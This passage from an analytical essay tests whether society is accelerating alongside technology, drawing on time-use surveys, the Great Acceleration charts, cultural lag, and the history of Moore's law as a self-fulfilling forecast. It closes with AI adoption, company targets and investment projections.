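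Sullivan and Gershuny compared two British surveys taken 15 years apart and found no general speed-up, either in the diaries or in how rushed people said they felt. This is a fairly strong result, because smartphones and fast home Internet connections spread through Britain between the surveys. The comparison also doesn't rely on asking people whether life is faster than it used to be, which they have said for generations.

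American surveys suggest that a sense of hurry can fall as well as rise. John Robinson reported in *Americans Less Rushed But No Happier* (2013) that the share of Americans who always felt rushed had declined since 2004. Unemployment may explain part of the fall, since the later surveys followed the financial crisis.

Diaries have a serious gap because they usually leave out brief interruptions. Someone who checks a phone for 15 seconds four times in ten minutes will usually write down a single activity, such as watching television. If daily life has sped up mainly through such interruptions, the diaries would not show it. They are much better at detecting skipped breaks and the other kinds of hurry Rosa describes.

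### Steep charts and falling growth rates

For society as a whole, the best-known evidence is a set of 24 charts called the Great Acceleration. The chemist Will Steffen and colleagues updated them in 2015. Twelve track human activity, including population, energy use, large dams, motor vehicles and international tourism. The other twelve track the environment, including carbon dioxide, surface temperature and tropical forest loss. The charts run from 1750 to 2010, and most of them bend sharply upwards around 1950.

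The charts use ordinary axes, on which any exponential growth looks like acceleration. International tourist arrivals, for example, rose from about 25 million in 1950 to 278 million in 1980 and 950 million in 2010. The line gets steeper because the average yearly gain rose from about 8 million in the first 30 years to 22 million in the next 30. But the growth rate halved, from 8.4 to 4.2 per cent a year, so tourism slowed down by the definition used for computing. Growth in world energy use also slowed, from about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to less than 2 per cent in the 2010s.

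The charts are still good evidence for one acceleration around the middle of the century, when many activities began to grow faster at about the same time. The shared timing supports a common cause, such as cheap oil and postwar reconstruction, but gives little support to the idea of a process that has kept accelerating since.

The geographer Danny Dorling argues in *Slowdown* (2020) that the acceleration is over. He plots the level of a quantity against how much it changes in each period, so a slowdown appears as a curve turning back towards zero change. World population, his main example, is still growing, but its yearly gain peaked at just over 90 million around 1990. He finds a similar slowdown in many other series, including birth rates and the number of Wikipedia articles, but names global temperature as an important exception.

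Dorling's test for a slowdown is demanding, because the yearly gain can keep rising long after the growth rate has started to fall, as it did for tourism. A series that passes it has clearly stopped accelerating. But his selection of series is as open to bias as any list of accelerating technologies, and many of them have natural limits. A slowdown in births is weak evidence about whether institutions or working lives are changing faster. His data also end before the AI boom.

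### Many users, some firms, less output

The apparent speed of AI adoption depends heavily on who is adopting it. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. The three doublings took about nine, six and eight months. This growth is very fast but shows no clear acceleration. It could not continue for long, because doubling every eight months from October 2025 would take the number of users past the world's population in early 2028.

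ChatGPT also spread through phones and Internet connections that people already had, whereas early telephone companies had to string a wire to every house. An app's short adoption time therefore depends on infrastructure built over earlier decades, and comparing it with the telephone's makes the change in human behaviour look larger than it was.

Firms have moved more slowly. The US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to between 9 and 10 per cent two years later, a growth rate of roughly 60 per cent a year. In late 2025 the Bureau changed the question to cover AI in any business function, including marketing and accounts. The share answering yes to the new question rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026),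 a growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. If the two series were joined in one chart, the change in wording alone would make adoption appear to almost double within weeks.

The effect on output is smaller still. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. This is what one would expect if coding counted for about a quarter of the work in a release and everything else stayed the same, since 2.8^0.25 is about 1.3. The other work includes deciding what to build, testing it and finding people who want it. Releases will catch up if programmers just need time to reorganise that work around AI, but not if they are producing code that nobody needs.

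### Ogburn's cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn argued in *Social Change* (1922) that tools and machines usually change first, and that the laws, customs and organisations that depend on them adjust later. He called the delay "cultural lag". His main example was industrial accidents. Machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers by about 1870, but the law still made them prove in court that their employer was at fault. Most states began to require compensation only after 1910.

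Whether a lag counts against joint acceleration depends on how it compares with technology's doubling time. Suppose that institutions follow technology exactly, L years late, and that technology grows at the rate g. Technology is then always ahead by a factor of

e^(gL).

If technology grows 7 per cent a year and institutions lag 20 years behind, technology stays at about 4 times the level institutions have adapted to. Society keeps pace in the sense that this gap is constant. If technology's growth rate doubles and the lag stays at 20 years, institutions eventually change twice as fast too, but the gap widens to a factor of about 16. To keep it at 4, the lag would have to fall to 10 years.

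Ogburn's theory is therefore compatible with joint acceleration, and if the lag is constant, the strain should even grow as technology speeds up. Evidence that institutions' pace of change stayed flat for much longer than the usual lag would refute joint acceleration.

By this measure, the arrival of technology has roughly kept up with computing. The telephone took 49 years to reach the average country. Computing per dollar was then doubling every seven years, according to Gray's figures, so it doubled about seven times over that period. Personal computers took 14 years, during which computing per dollar doubled every 2.3 years, or about six times. The comparison is crude, because telephones did not depend on calculating machines, but it shows that adoption times and doubling times shrank by similar proportions.

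Lawmaking probably hasn't kept up. A legislature that takes two years to pass a bill is no slower than many were a century ago, but METR's time horizon for AI doubled about every four and a half months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, it would grow roughly 40-fold before the bill passed.

Ogburn's idea can be made to fit any result, because a believer in joint acceleration can count fast institutional change as support and explain slow change as lag. The theory becomes testable only when someone states the expected delay in advance. Judging by electric power, a reasonable estimate might be several decades. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David found that the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after firms had redesigned their buildings and given each machine its own motor.

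### Delays and jobs as a test

The most useful measure of adoption would be the time from a product's first sale until half of its potential users have it, recorded for every product in a category chosen beforehand, including the failures. For institutions, researchers could record how long after the first sale a country adopts its first law, safety standard and school course about the product. If society is accelerating, these delays should shrink. Products that run on existing phones belong in a separate group.

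Employment data cover a longer period and have no fixed limit on how soon change can come. In 2024 the economists David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers added up how much each occupation's share of American employment had risen or fallen in each period since 1880. They found that the mix of occupations changed less between 1990 and 2017 than in any earlier period they measured. Computers and the Internet spread during those years, yet they moved fewer people between occupations than the decline of farming and the growth of factories and offices had.

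The low turnover of occupations from 1990 to 2017 is the strongest evidence against the idea that working lives are changing ever faster. It is also the easiest to overturn, because the same method can be applied to new data. If AI is making society change as fast as technology again, occupations should turn over faster between 2025 and 2035 than they did in the mid-twentieth century. If turnover stays near its 1990 to 2017 level while AI keeps improving at its recent pace, a cultural lag could explain the difference, but for no longer than the roughly 40 years it lasted with electric motors.

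## Whether forecasts bring about the growth they predict

Society can also influence technology through people's expectations. Moore's law is the best-documented case. If chip makers believe that their rivals will double the number of transistors on a chip every two years, they have a strong reason to do the same, and their spending helps make the belief true. If expectations helped keep the doubling regular, that regularity is evidence of how firms plan as well as of what can be done with silicon.

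### From an observation to a target

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, had very little data when he made his forecast in 1965. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Is This Really the Anniversary of Moore’s Law?*, the number of components on a chip had doubled every year, from about 8 in 1962 to about 64 in 1965. He predicted ten more doublings, to about 65,000 components in 1975.

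Moore's argument was about cost. In *Establishing Moore's Law*, Mollick (2006) explains that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon but makes a flaw more likely to ruin the whole circuit. In any given year, the cost per component is therefore lowest at a certain number of components per chip, and Moore plotted how that number had risen.

Publishing a forecast was not enough to make it come true. In *Moore's Law at Forty*, Moore (2006) recalls a 1964 panel of semiconductor executives who made forecasts for ten years ahead. One expected the industry to make 750 million logic gates a year, another expected 250,000 gates on each silicon wafer, and a third expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Together, these forecasts implied that the whole industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000. The forecast of 750 million gates was far too low.

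Moore's forecast for 1975 came true, but he then predicted slower growth, with the doubling time for transistors per chip lengthening to about two years by 1980. He thought that clever circuit design had contributed more to past growth than larger chips or finer lines had, and that a new type of memory, the charge-coupled device, would soon leave designers little wasted space to eliminate. The new memory failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and growth slowed almost immediately, to the rate Moore had predicted but sooner than he expected. Between 1975 and 2015, doubling every year would have produced about a million times as many transistors per chip as doubling every two years.

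Mollick concludes that Moore's law is a series of different laws that replaced one another. The data behind it were also selective. Moore's 1975 graph shows no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he could find none close to the complexity manufacturers could have achieved. When Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph for a wider audience in 1977, he left out this context, so growth looked unbroken.

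Historians disagree about when the forecast became a target. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think "anybody was planning their business around it" in 1975. Lécuyer (2020) argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore designed the law as a tool to drive innovation, sell Fairchild's and Intel's chips, and beat their competitors. Moore and his colleagues then promoted it widely, because Intel could keep up the pace only if other companies developed the necessary materials and machines. Both accounts can be right if Moore used the forecast before anyone else relied on it. But Lécuyer worked from Moore's papers as well as interviews, whereas Moore spoke to Mollick thirty years after the event.

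Moore's forecast also needed a technical basis before people would act on it. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* says people commonly assumed smaller transistors would work less well. Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, showed that they would work better, and took Moore's latest plots on visits to companies, universities and the military.

### Why firms could neither lag nor leap ahead

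Mollick thinks Japanese competition did the most to set the pace, beginning in the late 1970s. Memory chips from different makers were interchangeable, so buyers chose mainly by price, and costs fell quickly as production grew. The first firm to sell a new generation could therefore undercut firms that came later.

Most American firms making the 64K memory chip used new techniques to try to get a head start on the next generation. They ran into unforeseen problems and reached the market almost two years after the Japanese, who had only improved their 16K designs. Mollick argues that such a delay would once have slowed the whole industry. This time, the late firms lost their customers instead.

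Firms lost money if they moved too slowly or attempted too much at once. Such competition keeps an industry close to a steady rate, so it explains exponential growth better than it explains acceleration. Memory density doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, but the trend accounts for only 76 per cent of the variation among the 43 chips in Mollick's data. Individual products were therefore much less regular than the reputation of Moore's law suggests.

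### Roadmaps for an industry

A chip maker cannot keep to a schedule alone. It needs wafers, light-sensitive chemicals, test equipment and machines that print circuits, which come from separate companies and take years to develop. A supplier that finishes two years before the others has no market for its product until they finish too. If a new generation of chips needs six advances, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready on time, there is only a 53 per cent chance that all six will be.

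In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, began publishing roadmaps to reduce this risk. Its committees started from the expected rate of progress, worked out what each future generation would require, and identified the unsolved problems. Suppliers could then see what they needed to have ready and when. Companies from Europe and Asia joined at the end of the decade, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.

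Kevin Kelly's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* (The Technium, 2009) collects participants' views. Mead told an interviewer that the law is "about human belief", because people put effort into what they think is possible. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it progressed more slowly than the law predicted.

Moore also described how companies, once they recognised that a new manufacturing process arrived every three years, began to introduce one every two years to get ahead of their competitors. "We changed the slope," he said. Each new process roughly halves the area of a transistor, so the shorter interval produced a single acceleration, raising the annual growth in density due to new processes from about 26 to 41 per cent.

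The sociologist MacKenzie describes the same process more generally in *Knowing Machines* (1996), where he compares a technological trajectory to an institution, which lasts because people have an interest in it and expect it to continue. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* similarly compares Moore's Law to economic laws, which depend on real scarcity but also respond to what presidents and central banks announce.

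*Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) argues that promises turn into requirements. Engineers promise a result to win support, their funders and rivals start to count on it, and the engineers then have to deliver. Van Lente and Arie Rip later called such expectations "prospective structures", meaning plans for the future that assign people roles before anyone has filled them. But shared expectations can determine what people work on without making it succeed. In the worldwide race for high-definition television, one of Van Lente's own examples, European companies and governments spent years on an analogue system, then abandoned it in 1993 as digital television overtook it.

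### Kelly's case that the curve came first

Kelly accepts that firms use these curves as targets, but he argues that the targets did not create the trends. Hard-disk storage began to improve exponentially in 1956, nine years before Moore's article. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves for the falling cost of DNA sequencing, reviewers told him that they knew of no evidence for an exponential fall. Kurzweil's series for computing begins around 1900, when nobody could have been planning to keep up with it.

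The lack of a public roadmap for hard disks doesn't show that progress was uncoordinated, because a company can have a private target. Kelly himself reports that IBM owned the patents and set the pace at about 25 per cent a year until 1991, which kept its profits high. Smaller competitors then improved faster, so IBM raised its target to 60 per cent, and by the late 1990s density was more than doubling every year. DNA sequencing is a better example of uncoordinated progress in its early years, but from 2004 the US government funded research aimed at sequencing a human genome for $1,000.

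Kelly's best evidence is early computing, which shows that calculation could get steadily cheaper without a shared forecast. But by Gray's figures, computing per dollar doubled only about every seven years in that period, so the early record doesn't explain the much faster rate that came later.

Kelly also asks why solar panels and batteries had not improved like chips if belief was enough. He wrote in 2009 that solar prices were falling, but not exponentially. Farmer and Lafond's longer series shows an exponential fall of about 10 per cent a year. His example is still useful, because solar panels did not improve as fast as chips even though investors had every reason to want them to.

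Kelly recounts that the US Air Force plotted the speed records of aircraft in 1953. The curve implied that a vehicle could reach orbital speed within four years, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Soviet engineers were presumably not trying to match an American chart, so the forecast probably didn't bring about the launch. But Kelly chose this example after the forecast had come true, and top speeds levelled off soon after the Moon landings.

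His compromise is that the nature of matter makes progress in chips inevitable, while money and institutions determine its speed. The evidence is stronger for the claim about speed. Besides the changes of pace at IBM and among chip makers, he cites the network engineer Larry Roberts, who found that the cost of communications halved every 79 months before deregulation around 1993 and every 12 months afterwards. However, new fibre-optic technology arrived at the same time, so the faster fall cannot be credited to deregulation alone.

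### Exponential growth from percentage goals

The physicist Vladimir Shiltsev offers an explanation that needs no long-range forecast. Shiltsev (2011), in *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems*, points out that engineers usually set the goal for each project as a percentage gain over what they have already achieved. If each step adds a share m, performance after n steps is

(1 + m)ⁿ

times the original level. With k steps a year, the growth rate is k · ln(1 + m), which stays constant as long as the steps come equally often and are equally large.

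His main example is the Tevatron, a particle collider near Chicago. Between 2001 and 2011, its operators made about 30 improvements that raised the collision rate by an average of 14 per cent each, for a 50-fold increase overall. The rate doubled about every 1.4 years from 2002 to 2007, but only about every six years after that. At 14 per cent per improvement, this requires nearly four improvements a year in the first period and fewer than one a year in the second.

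Shiltsev found exponential growth in many other fields. The doubling times below are calculated from his estimates.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the fastest computers | 1993–2010 | 1.1 years |
| Performance of fusion reactors | 1969–1999 | 1.7 years |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2009 | 1.9 years |
| Light from one LED | 1969–2000 | 2.3 years |
| Power of the strongest lasers | 1975–2000 | 2.3 years |
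| Energy of particle accelerators | 1930–1990 | 3.6 years |
| Protons accelerated in one pulse | 1960–2009 | 5.0 years |

Most of these fields had nothing like the semiconductor roadmap, so regular growth doesn't require one. The table also weakens an argument for the common-cause claim. Unrelated technologies could all grow exponentially because engineers everywhere plan in percentages, even if no knowledge passes between the fields.

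But setting a goal of 14 per cent doesn't explain why engineers can reach it. Mark Kryder, a hard-disk executive, told Kelly that companies need a year or two to bring out a new product and that almost any engineer can deliver a twofold improvement. Kelly replies that engineers in many other industries work to similar schedules without achieving exponential growth. Shiltsev's model applies while a field still has improvements to find, and he notes that growth fades when they run out. The model produces acceleration only if the steps become larger or more frequent.

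### What happened when the roadmap ended

The last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016. Its successor focuses more on what future computers will need to do and less on shrinking transistors on schedule. If the roadmap had kept progress going, we would expect progress to have slowed soon after the last edition.

According to the Wikipedia article *Moore's law*, processor designers report that progress fell below the predicted pace around 2010. Intel kept setting targets but missed them. Its 10-nanometre process, for example, reached large-scale production several years late. Investment and belief in the forecast were not enough to maintain the predicted pace.

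Progress continued after 2016. Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor* reports that chips with 30 billion transistors still matched Moore's 1975 prediction in 2017. Later results depend on what one counts as a chip. Nvidia's P100 had 15.3 billion transistors in 2016 and its B200 had 208 billion in 2024, a doubling every 2.1 years. But the B200 joins two pieces of silicon, and counting only one gives a doubling time of 2.9 years.

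The end of the roadmap looks more like a result of the slowdown than its cause. As factories became more expensive, fewer companies could afford the newest ones, which left fewer companies for a shared plan to coordinate. When Intel fell behind, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC overtook it, much as Japanese firms had overtaken American ones with the 64K chip. The evidence suggests that targets and competition influenced when each generation of chips arrived, within limits set by physics and cost.

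### Forecasts that attract money or prompt restraint

Besides giving firms a timetable, a forecast can attract the money that growth needs. In Bloom and colleagues' model, if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the number of transistors on a chip would have grown only about a thousandfold by 2014, instead of three-million-fold. Forecasts were only part of the reason companies spent more, since rising sales paid for much of the research, but few companies would have built a factory for the next generation of chips if they hadn't expected that generation to arrive.

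A forecast can also attract investment without producing the growth it predicts. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies and the US Commerce Department repeated the claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12-fold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and a colleague estimated that traffic was doubling only about once a year. Investors paid for far more optical fibre than anyone could use, and many of the companies later went bankrupt.

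People may also react to a forecast by preventing what it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton described this in 1936, using the example of Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer. Merton argued that socialist ideas encouraged workers to organise and bargain for better conditions, which slowed the decline Marx had predicted. Such a forecast is hard to judge from outcomes alone, because it may look wrong even if it was a reasonable account of what would have happened without the response.

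### The same effects in AI

OpenAI has set dated targets, much as chip makers do. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI said it had reached the first goal on 6 September 2026. The timing fits the idea that a target determines the pace of progress, but OpenAI defined the goal and measured the result itself. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A company can meet a deadline by choosing a definition that its system already satisfies, which is much harder when the target is the number of transistors on a chip.

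Forecasts also guide spending, because companies have to order chips and electricity long before they know what their models will be able to do. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before. A forecast that is too low can hold growth back. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in May 2026 that the company had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, but revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter.

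In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on the industry to coordinate its pace, and Altman agreed. OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable models and shelved a new release after incidents and worrying test results, so it was reacting mainly to what its systems had already done. But if developers do slow down together, growth below the *AI 2027* curve won't show that the forecast overestimated how fast AI could have improved.

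### What a regular trend is worth as evidence

A shared target can make a trend look more reliable than it is. In Farmer and Lafond's model, a bad year has a permanent effect, but firms with a shared target have a reason to catch up afterward, which keeps the data closer to the trend line. A forecaster who estimates future errors from such a period will make the error margins too narrow, because they will be right only if firms keep catching up. If firms stop believing in the target or can no longer afford to pursue it, the trend can change quickly after decades of regular growth.

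One way to allow for this is to estimate how much money the trend needs. If the four companies' investment kept growing by 77 per cent a year, it would reach about $12.6 trillion in 2031, roughly a tenth of what the world now produces in a year. Investment cannot grow that fast for long, so any AI trend that depends on such growth will slow unless developers find cheaper ways to make progress.
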